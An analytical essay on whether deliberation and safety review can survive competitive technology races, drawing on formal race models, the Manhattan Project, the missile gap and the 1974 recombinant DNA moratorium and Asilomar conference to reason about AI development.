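# Is deliberation compatible with competitive AI development? Evidence from past dual-use races

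## The claim that racing leaves no time to think, and how past races can test it

A technology race is a competition in which each side expects to lose something important if a rival finishes first. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons and to reach the Moon. In the late 1970s, several research teams raced to make human insulin with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Today, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete to build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Politicians in the United States also talk of a second race, against China.

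Deliberation means thinking and arguing about what to do and how, in a way that can still change the decision. Many people who work on AI doubt that it can survive an AI race. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, says that industry, government and society may need the option to buy time, and that intense competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that nobody is willing to stop alone. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) had already warned that talk of a race, as well as a real one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance.

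### Two versions of the claim

People switch between a strong and a weak version of this claim. The strong version is that racing makes deliberation impossible, because a rival will have settled the matter before anyone has thought it through. The weak version is that racing limits deliberation, so that fewer decisions get a review, and those reviews are shorter, involve fewer people and consider fewer options.

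A single program could refute the strong claim if it had a close rival, people who knew the facts argued about a decision that was still open, and their arguments changed what the program did. No number of such examples would refute the weak claim, that racing reduces deliberation, because testing it requires a comparison. Programs under heavy competitive pressure would have to review as many decisions, for as long and with as wide a range of options, as similar programs under little pressure. The comparison can also be made within a single program. If the weak claim is right, review should shrink when a rival draws close and recover when the rival falls back. Review that held steady or grew as the rival drew close would count against it. Review could grow because an accident can make a competitor lose the race, and researchers use formal models of races to study when that risk is reason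 enough to be careful.

Whether history can test the claim depends on how racing is defined. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. It counts an actor as racing to AGI if the actor's decisions about AI development are driven mainly by the goal of getting there before others. Such an actor will avoid rules and self-imposed limits that slow its own work. This definition makes the strong claim nearly true by stipulation, so no history could test it. The broader definition, which requires only a rival and a feared loss, leaves open how the competitors behave.

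Most arguments researchers have made about AI support the weak claim at best. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect a race to cut the time available for alignment research (work on making AI systems act as intended), draw resources away from it, and breed secrecy, which makes public debate harder. These effects would still leave some room for research and debate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also supports the weak claim, since participants who lagged were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

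Some people believe racing can even create time to think. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard for a healthy lead over its rivals, then use part of that lead time to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the leader will want to use it that way, and they see little concern for alignment in the Trump administration's pursuit of AI dominance. We can check whether the leaders of past races used their leads this way.

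### Pausing and decoupling

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished deliberation from competition. He used "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning about the world and from each other, resolving disagreements, and finding better ways to do all of this. Competition included making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He expected competition to accelerate as AI systems began to compete on people's behalf. He feared that it would shape people's values for them, because it favors communities that can win a fight and pushes them to delegate to whichever AI is available first.

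The obvious remedy is to pause all or part of the competition until people have finished deliberating. Christiano did not dismiss this, but he thought it would be hard. Two rivals, Alice and Bob in his example, would have to halt both their fighting and any economic development that could put one of them ahead later. As a stopgap he proposed decoupling, in which Alice and Bob keep competing but don't let the contest affect the result of their deliberation. Pausing is then the special case in which deliberation finishes before competition starts.

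Christiano thought that without AI, deliberation can be decoupled from competition only to a limited extent, because people who compete for years and plan to think afterwards will have changed by then. He hoped that AI systems that reliably do what their owners intend could handle the competing while the owners took their time to deliberate. AI systems with other goals would bind deliberation to competition more tightly than before. Even with reliable systems, he saw two problems. Persuasion is part of honest discussion, but people can also use it to gain an advantage over each other. And if Alice and Bob talk slowly while the competition runs at full speed, one of them may be plainly stronger before they agree on anything. They will then have lost the chance to make the bargain both would have accepted while neither knew who would win.

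Christiano also conceded that competition penalizes bad thinking, since a community that reasons poorly normally loses ground to people with more accurate views. Full decoupling would remove that penalty. He called the check neither robust nor optimal, and on balance he remained comfortable with decoupling. Wei Dai, whose earlier comments had inspired part of the argument, suggested that deliberation may have got as far as it did only because competition spread good intellectual habits, and that very few people may know how to keep those habits without it. Dai guessed that failures of deliberation could easily forfeit more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed about a fifth, and thought competition might halve the more avoidable part of that loss. Neither offered data for these figures.

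Shapiro (2017) raises a parallel objection from political science in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*. He argues that deliberation undermines the competition between political programs on which democracy depends, and that people with intense preferences and abundant resources easily hijack the institutions meant to encourage deliberation. A technical review board can be captured in the same way, so its existence alone proves little.

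Christiano was writing about humanity's long-run values and a process that might take a generation. The historical cases are much smaller in scope (a committee, a set of laboratory rules, one weapon), but the structure carries over. A moratorium is a partial pause because, unlike a ban, it suspends stated activities only until a stated condition holds. Molecular biologists called for one in 1974 on certain recombinant DNA experiments. A review board is a partial decoupling of deliberation from competition if it works while the program continues and its members are not responsible for the schedule.

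### Methods that assume there is time

People already have methods for thinking about a technology while they build it, but one criticism is that these methods need conditions a race destroys. One such method is responsible innovation, an approach from the 2010s meant to keep research in line with the public interest. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten wrote in 2013 that it requires innovators to anticipate consequences, include the people affected, question their own purposes, and change course in response to what they learn.

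*Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative, argues that responsible innovation assumes time to think, openness and collective deliberation. OpenAI's o1/Deep Research, an AI research tool, prepared the text, and Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, reviewed and edited it. It uses *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, as a stress test. If capabilities jump every month, companies guard their results as trade or state secrets, and governments measure success in national power, a public consultation would start without the facts it needs and finish too late to affect the decision.

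ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024) reports that Maynard asked a seminar what happens when consequences emerge much faster than people can innovate their way out of them. Inglesant (2025), in *Responsible AI*, wrote that the AI boom threatens to run over responsible innovation like a steamroller, citing Britain's plan to become an "AI maker" as one example.

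The evidence in the Arizona State text is weaker than its argument requires. It reports that major technology firms cut their ethics teams, and that a 2023 open letter from more than 1,000 experts calling for a temporary pause on large training runs was widely ignored. It also notes that in early 2025 a new US administration revoked an order requiring developers of the most advanced models to share safety-test results with the government. In these cases people chose less review, which doesn't show that review had become impossible. An administration that favors deregulation might have dropped the rule even without a rival. The text itself concludes only that responsible innovation is insufficient alone, not that it is obsolete.

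One of the three conditions can also fail while the others hold. A secret program loses the public's judgment, which is a serious loss, but it can still admit reviewers with security clearances, so some deliberation can go on inside it.

### Means and ends

Nuclear physics, rocketry, genetic engineering and AI are all dual-use technologies, meaning they have both peaceful uses and harmful or military ones. The same rocket can carry a crew or a warhead. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, noted in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that AI agents can now discover and exploit flaws in real software, which could enable cyberattacks at scale. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair those flaws. People have reason to develop such technologies quickly for their benefits, but also to debate their harms.

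Review of means is deliberation about how to do the work safely, assuming it will go ahead. NASA's rules for isolating astronauts who came back from the Moon are an example, since the people who wrote them were not deciding whether to go. Review of ends asks whether to do the work at all, and what it is for. An example is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the competitors declared space the "province of all mankind" two years before the first Moon landing. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* credits the space race with helping to bring the treaty about.

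Competition probably restricts deliberation about ends more than deliberation about means. A competitor can accept a safety rule and still hope to win, but one that decides not to build gives up that chance. So a program might have plenty of safety review and no occasion on which anyone could ask whether to continue. Such a program would refute the strong claim for means but not for ends. It is also what we would expect if the weak claim, that racing narrows deliberation, is true.

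### The four questions

How much a past program can say about either claim depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Was there a live rival?
2. Did reviewers have time and information?
3. Could they change or stop the work?
4. Did they, and at what cost?

The test has to ask whether a past program had a rival, because unhurried review in an uncontested program proves nothing about races. AI shows why this can be hard to answer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who says the US-China race began as a fiction and largely remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. On this view, the real race is among companies based mostly in the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way, and Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence,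 AI far more capable than any human. Yet *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes Axios reporters who recalled that President Biden's senior officials, in private, calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. People who wrongly believe they have a rival feel the same pressure as people who are right, so the test should use what participants expected at the time, even if historians later find that the other side was far behind.

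Reviewers need time and information together. They can't do much if they have a year but no access to the design, or if they get the full design the night before launch. Whether they have authority is a separate question, because the people running a program can listen to an advisory committee and then proceed as planned.

Answering the last question requires identifying a specific change, such as a redesigned part, a postponed test or an experiment that nobody ran, and how much money, time or lead was lost as a result. Approval without changes is ambiguous, because the work may have been sound or the reviewers may have approved it without real scrutiny.

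A program that meets all four criteria refutes the strong claim, at least for the kind of review it had. If a program fails any of them, it matters which one, because reviewers who lacked information needed a different remedy from reviewers whom nobody had to obey.

### Limits of the method

The few cases here were chosen because they included review, so they are selected on the outcome. They can show that deliberation is possible in a race, which is enough to refute the strong claim, but they can't show how often races allow it. Changes within a single program as the pressure on it rose or fell are a better test of the weak claim.

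Some of the feared hazards also turned out to be small. The Apollo astronauts brought back no lunar germs, and recombinant microbes have proved much less dangerous than many biologists feared in 1974. Such cases can show that a racing program made room for caution, but not that the caution saved anyone. They may also understate the burden of review when the danger is real, since people can relax a rule quickly once a hazard proves small.

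The absence of a disaster is also hard to interpret, because safeguards may have prevented one, the danger may have been slight, or people may have been lucky. Rendall and colleagues think the absence of nuclear war so far has led states and societies to behave as if deterrence will succeed forever, although they regard its failure in the long run as a statistical near-certainty. A partial solution is to give a review credit for hazards that its members found and engineers then fixed, or for near misses in which an identifiable safeguard prevented a disaster, but not for the mere absence of a catastrophe.

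The comparison should include failures as well as successes, because successes alone cannot show which features mattered. If one program fixed its hazards and another left known hazards in place for years, but both had expert committees, then a committee was not enough, and something else made the difference, perhaps who could stop the work. The failures need as much scrutiny as the successes, because tight budgets, quarrels between agencies and inertia can weaken a review board even when there is no competitor. A failure with those causes is not evidence about racing.

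## When skipping review pays, and when it does not

A competitor that stops to review its work lowers its chance of an accident, but it loses time and may not finish first. Researchers have built formal models of this tradeoff. The models suggest which facts about a race should determine whether competitors keep reviewing their work, though they can't prove how any real program behaved.

### A race to build the first AI

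*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

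A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team gains by changing its own. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, the chance that the AI works times the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. But in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway, trimming safety makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. Danger therefore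 rises with the number of teams and their enmity. It falls when *μ* is large, because differences in skill then matter more than what a team can gain by cutting corners.

The results change when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weak ones cut corners, so a reckless winner emerges only when all the teams are weak. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ. It can afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, so a wide margin allows full precautions and a tie allows none. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

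| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but the other patterns have exceptions. For example, when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, adding teams can reduce danger because a weak team is then less likely to win.

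The model leaves out two possibilities that matter a great deal for review. Teams can't respond to each other, because each chooses only once. A disaster also can't be worse than losing to a rival at maximum enmity, because both are worth 0.

### What later models changed

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so the better performer doesn't always win. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage in performance improves the odds of winning. When decisiveness is low, states don't cut safety because they gain little by it. Knowing a rival's capability can then make the race safer, since two states that find they are far apart compete less. The opposite effect, in which states that find they are close abandon precautions to win, dominates only in highly decisive races.

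The authors suggest that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as physicists learned more. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would finish a bomb. This fits the model, but the authors infer decisiveness from how confident people sounded, and admit decisiveness is hard to quantify.

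In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model states that can wait until they understand a technology better before using it. In their model, the dangerous competitor is often the one behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy will use it while still behind, and the shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up. So a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind, whereas in Armstrong's model it is when teams know each other's capabilities. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also found that making a technology safer can tempt states to use it more recklessly, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

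*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which rivals could hold back out of self-interest. Both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but if one races, the other does better to race too. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, so restraint depends on each state's confidence that the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better to race whatever the other does.

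*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. Unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, catastrophe can be worse than total defeat. If catastrophe is bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If the states are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. In some cases between these two, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

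Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a similar result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* for two firms that can keep adjusting their speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms share a risk of disaster whenever the leader's capabilities get ahead of that research. The firms race when this risk is low, but permanent all-out racing is not an equilibrium when it is high. In the middle range, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are equilibria, and neither firm can move them from one to the other alone. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed.

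Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint gets harder when firms can hide new capabilities for longer. In their model, a firm that sees a rival speeding up can respond, and the threat of that response keeps both firms slow. This is compatible with Armstrong's result that ignorance is safest, because the teams in Armstrong's model can use information only to decide how many corners to cut.

Each of these later models has exactly two competitors, but two other models from 2026 allow for more. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs as they progress from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Three racing labs take 18 months and run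 a 75% risk of catastrophe. The risk is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. If the three labs followed a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, they would take 69 months and run a 6% risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the danger.

A lab gets the whole benefit of its own speed, including better odds of beating the others, but counts only its share of the hazard it adds. One lab slowing down alone therefore achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. The rule also has to cover speed. When Gan raised the share of computing power every lab used for safety from 5% to 25% but did not limit speed, the labs raised capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk still fell, but only to 54%.

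### A two-month review

A small example shows how these forces can change a decision. Suppose a racer can finish now or spend two months on a review that cuts its accident risk from 20% to 10%. First place is worth 100 and second place 40. A racer that has an accident forfeits the prize and loses 200. The rival is equally likely to finish at any point in the next 12 months.

If the racer skips review, it will certainly finish first, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. If it reviews, the rival has a one-in-six chance of finishing first, which lowers the average prize to 90. The expected payoff is then 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 200 = 61, so reviewing is the better choice.

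The answer depends on who bears the cost of an accident and how close the rival is:

| Who bears the 200, and when the rival finishes | Skip review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| The racer, within 12 months | 40 | 61 |
| Someone else, within 12 months | 80 | 81 |
| The racer, within 4 months | 40 | 43 |
| Someone else, within 4 months | 80 | 63 |

Neither change alone makes skipping review the better choice, but the two together clearly do. A racer that bears the losses from its accidents gains from review if the rival's window is longer than 3.6 months, but that threshold rises to 10.8 months if an accident only makes the racer forfeit the prize.

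Now suppose the rival has to do the same two-month review. Its window moves back by two months, so the racer can review and still finish first. Review is then worth 70, or 90 if someone else bears the 200, and is better than skipping however narrow the window. But the rival expects to come second and may still want to skip its own review to catch up, so someone has to enforce the rule on it.

The example leaves out the rival's accidents, which can reverse the answer. Suppose that, as in Armstrong's model, only the first to finish risks an accident, and that the rival never reviews. If the rival finishes first, there is a 20% chance of an accident in which the racer loses 200 and its second-place prize. With a 12-month window, review is now worth 57, still more than the 40 from skipping it. With a 4-month window, the value of review drops from 43 to 31, so the racer should skip it. A careful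 competitor can therefore decide to rush because it thinks its rival is careless. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly found that, with enough competitors, firms race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

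The example also assumes that the rival doesn't react and that the racer knows all the odds. It ignores a benefit that waiting may have. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that firms sometimes delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. The 200 covers only harm to the racer. If outsiders would suffer too, review can be worth having for everyone else even when the racer gains by skipping it.

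### Misjudging the rival

A racer has to act on what it believes about its rival, and in two nuclear races the United States got this badly wrong.

The United States began the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, largely out of fear that Germany would build them first. German scientists had been the first to split uranium. The historian Mark Walker writes in *Hitler’s Atomic Bomb* that German officials reviewed the research in the winter of 1941–42 and concluded that Germany could not make atomic bombs in time to affect the war. The army then handed the work to a civilian research council. The essay *Are you really in a race?* instead says that Hitler decided against a bomb program in June 1942, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* dates the German judgment to the end of 1942. These accounts differ on who decided and when, but in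 all of them Germany had no industrial bomb program on the American scale.

The Allies didn't know this. Preston (2017) writes that they had only fragments of intelligence and learned only shortly before Germany surrendered that there was no threat. According to *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, his core argument is that the German project mattered more for the fear it caused than for anything it achieved. Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. But the program continued after the Allies learned the truth, and the United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

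In the late 1950s, many American officials believed in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, later recalled secret predictions of several hundred Soviet missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. By his account, a new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, against about forty American missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the same totals and add that the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965. The count of four comes from a participant and may depend on which missiles count as operational, but even several times that number would have been far fewer than the Air Force expected.

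*Are you really in a race?* suggests that these fears brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and the missile build-up by about five years. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The essay also notes that American officials made the opposite error when they expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. The first Soviet test came in 1949, four years after the American one.

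In the worked example, a racer that bears no accident costs will skip review if it wrongly believes its rival will finish within four months. If it had no rival, review would have been worth 90 to it and skipping review 80. A racer that bears its own accident costs is harder to mislead, because it skips review only if it thinks the rival will finish within 3.6 months. False alarms should therefore undermine review most in programs whose leaders would not suffer from an accident.

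### Four predictions

The models and the example suggest four conditions under which review should survive a race:

1. *An accident would hurt the racer itself.* We should see more review of hazards that could kill a program's own people or end its funding than of hazards that fall mainly on outsiders. There is already some evidence against this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants chose repeatedly between a safe step and a faster, unsafe one that raised their own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe step. Participants responded more to what their opponent had just done, although the researchers found this only in exploratory analysis, after their planned hypotheses had failed.

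2. *Rivals face the same rule.* Competitors should accept delays under a common, enforced rule that they would refuse to impose on themselves. If a program kept up a costly review for years while its rivals did none, that would count against the prediction.

3. *The delay is small beside the lead.* What matters here is the lead that people believed they had. A program that dropped a two-week check while it thought it was a year ahead would be evidence against this prediction, and so would one that kept a six-month review with a rival apparently weeks behind. Companies face the same trade-off when they test AI models, since, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

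4. *Reviewers do not answer to the schedule.* None of these models includes a separate reviewer, so this prediction rests on an analogy with the worked example. A manager whose career depends on the finishing date, and who won't be blamed for an accident years later, is in the position of the racer that bears no accident cost. With a close rival, that manager does better to skip the review even if the organization as a whole would gain from it. If reviewers who report to such managers stop work as often as independent ones do, the prediction is wrong.

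## The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments until the risks were clearer. They had no power to enforce this. The moratorium lasted seven months, with no known violations, while molecular biologists kept competing in the rest of their work.

### A tumor virus in gut bacteria

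To make recombinant DNA, biologists cut DNA from two organisms with enzymes and join the pieces. To get many copies of the new molecule, they put it into a bacterium, often as part of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide and sometimes pass to one another. The usual host in the 1970s was a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut.

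Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumor cells. In 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to copy SV40 genes in *E. coli*. If the bacteria escaped and settled in someone's gut, they might spread cancer-causing DNA from person to person, and no one could retrieve them. Several million people had already received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 without any visible change in cancer rates, but this was weak evidence about bacteria that would keep multiplying the virus's genes inside the body.

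Mertz described her plan that June at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed and argued back, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But he then consulted other scientists, and most of them disliked the plan too. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily debated the hazards of genetic engineering over beer until midnight. By the end of the year Berg had shelved the experiment.

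Berg's group stopped alone, and other researchers overtook it. By June 1972 Mertz had made hybrid molecules that she could have tried to copy in *E. coli*, but she sterilized them instead. Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that these molecules might have made her the first person to demonstrate gene cloning, the copying of a chosen piece of DNA in a living cell. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, cloned DNA from bacteria in March 1973. By October they had also cloned frog DNA, working with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Berg learned of the frog experiment only afterwards and was upset.

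### From one laboratory to the whole field

Boyer described the bacterial work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. He and Cohen had used EcoRI, an enzyme that leaves sticky ends on the DNA it cuts, so any two pieces cut with it will join. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone called out. EcoRI made the technique easy enough for many more laboratories to use.

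Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the problem. They also voted to publish the request. The Singer–Söll letter appeared in *Science* that September.

The Academy put Berg in charge, and he and six others met for a day in April 1974. By then, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, other scientists had requested plasmids for the same kind of tumor-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he recalled being "really shocked."

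The group published its request on July 26 as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), usually known as the Berg letter. The signers included Cohen and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They agreed not to give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and not to join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. They asked other researchers to hold off too.

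They asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plans to join ordinary animal DNA, such as Morrow's frog DNA, to bacterial DNA, so the moratorium did not cover the work that had just caused so much excitement. David Baltimore, another signer, later explained that the case against these experiments was vaguer, and that a strong request would have made the whole letter harder to accept.

The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to contain them. This condition could have delayed the experiments for years, since the signers admitted they had little data. But they also called for an international meeting early in 1975, which gave the deferral a likely end date. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

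### The Asilomar meeting

About 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries met from February 24 to 27, 1975, at the Asilomar conference center in California. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH a few months after the meeting, gives the fullest account in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

The participants knew the techniques better than anyone but had little time to apply that knowledge. The panel on animal viruses misunderstood the schedule and wrote its report the night before the meeting opened. The panel on plasmids produced more material than the audience could absorb. Two British researchers presented evidence that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on such estimates, and that scientists did not dismiss the danger of turning the strain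 into a serious pathogen until 1977.

Argument did change the outcome, though. The virus panel first proposed to resume most work under existing rules for moderately risky tumor viruses. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, was the only panel member to dissent. He wanted experiments with animal viruses to wait for safer carriers of the new DNA. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted "biological containment", the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some participants stayed up late to design a safer carrier. A day later the virus panel unanimously endorsed biological containment alongside physical barriers.

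On the last evening, a panel of lawyers frightened the audience. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained that scientists could be liable for injuries and that the US Department of Labor might have authority over their laboratories. The organizers then worked through the night on a statement. They had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected to lose. But when the vote was held the next day, only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, raised their hands against the statement. Some of the support was grudging. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, said that "we voted positively in order to meet the deadline and get out".

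On February 28, the day after the meeting closed, the new NIH committee met for the first time and adopted the draft as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), matched each type of experiment to one of four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with air locks and showers. It replaced the moratorium as follows:

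| Experiment | Berg letter, 1974 | Asilomar statement, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding toxin genes to bacteria | Defer | Still defer |
| Making human pathogens resistant to more antibiotics | Defer in most cases | Moderate- or high-risk laboratory |
| Copying animal-virus DNA in bacteria | Defer | Moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria, with exceptions for purified, harmless segments |
| Copying random DNA from mammals or birds in bacteria | Weigh carefully | Moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria |
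| Copying frog or insect DNA in bacteria | Weigh carefully | Low-risk laboratory and the safest bacteria available |

Scientists still faced restrictions after the moratorium ended. Many experiments with animal viruses had to wait because the weakened bacteria were not ready. The rules for mammalian DNA became stricter than they had been during the moratorium. Watson later recalled that it took a couple of years before scientists could do what they wanted.

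### Why scientists complied

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many protested. Grace agrees, but her evidence comes from Berg and Singer, who organized the Asilomar meeting, and nobody was inspecting laboratories, so we can conclude only that there were no known violations. At least one scientist, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, gave up work in progress, writing to the signers that he would stop his plasmid experiments.

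One explanation is that the field was small, which the astronomer Martin Rees suspects made a voluntary consensus easier. But small numbers were not enough in an earlier case. Starting in the early 1970s, the NIH shared certain hybrid viruses only with outside researchers who signed an agreement about precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them broke it. The difference may be that nobody outside a laboratory could see how it handled its viruses, whereas a scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing the result, which would have revealed the violation. Fredrickson describes open publication as the way scientists secure priority, the main reward for a discovery.

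The signers' eminence and position in the field probably mattered too. Berg, Cohen and Boyer were among the people best placed to do the deferred experiments, so they were giving up opportunities of their own. Boyer's laboratory was also a major source of EcoRI, so a scientist who wanted to ignore the letter might have had to ask a signer for materials, although Berg later recalled that the reagents were on sale.

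The NIH had great leverage over scientists because, by Baltimore's estimate, it provided more than 90% of research money at the time. But it used that leverage to enforce the later guidelines, not the moratorium. In 1974, scientists could at most guess that enforcement was coming, because the NIH director promised prompt action on the day Berg announced the request for a moratorium.

Fear of legislation and lawsuits explains the vote at Asilomar better than it explains the seven-month moratorium that preceded it. Berg called the lawyers' session the turning point of the meeting, but it took place less than a day before the moratorium ended. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who attended, complained that his colleagues seemed more worried about being sued than about giving someone cancer. His complaint fits the prediction that competitors will keep review in place when an accident would hurt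 them.

Scientists may have observed the moratorium mainly because it was short and narrow and applied to everyone, so they lost little by stopping. Berg had lost ground when he stopped alone, but in 1974 the people who had overtaken him signed the same letter. This supports the prediction that competitors accept a delay more readily if their rivals face it too. Berg's earlier decision is evidence against that prediction, because he kept to it for more than two years while others were free to continue.

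### How strong the rivalry was

Scientists competed fiercely. In 1971 Lewis was withholding his hybrid viruses, partly for safety reasons. Watson, then director of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, confronted him and threatened to complain to the director of the NIH, to *Science* and to Congress. Lewis sent samples the next month.

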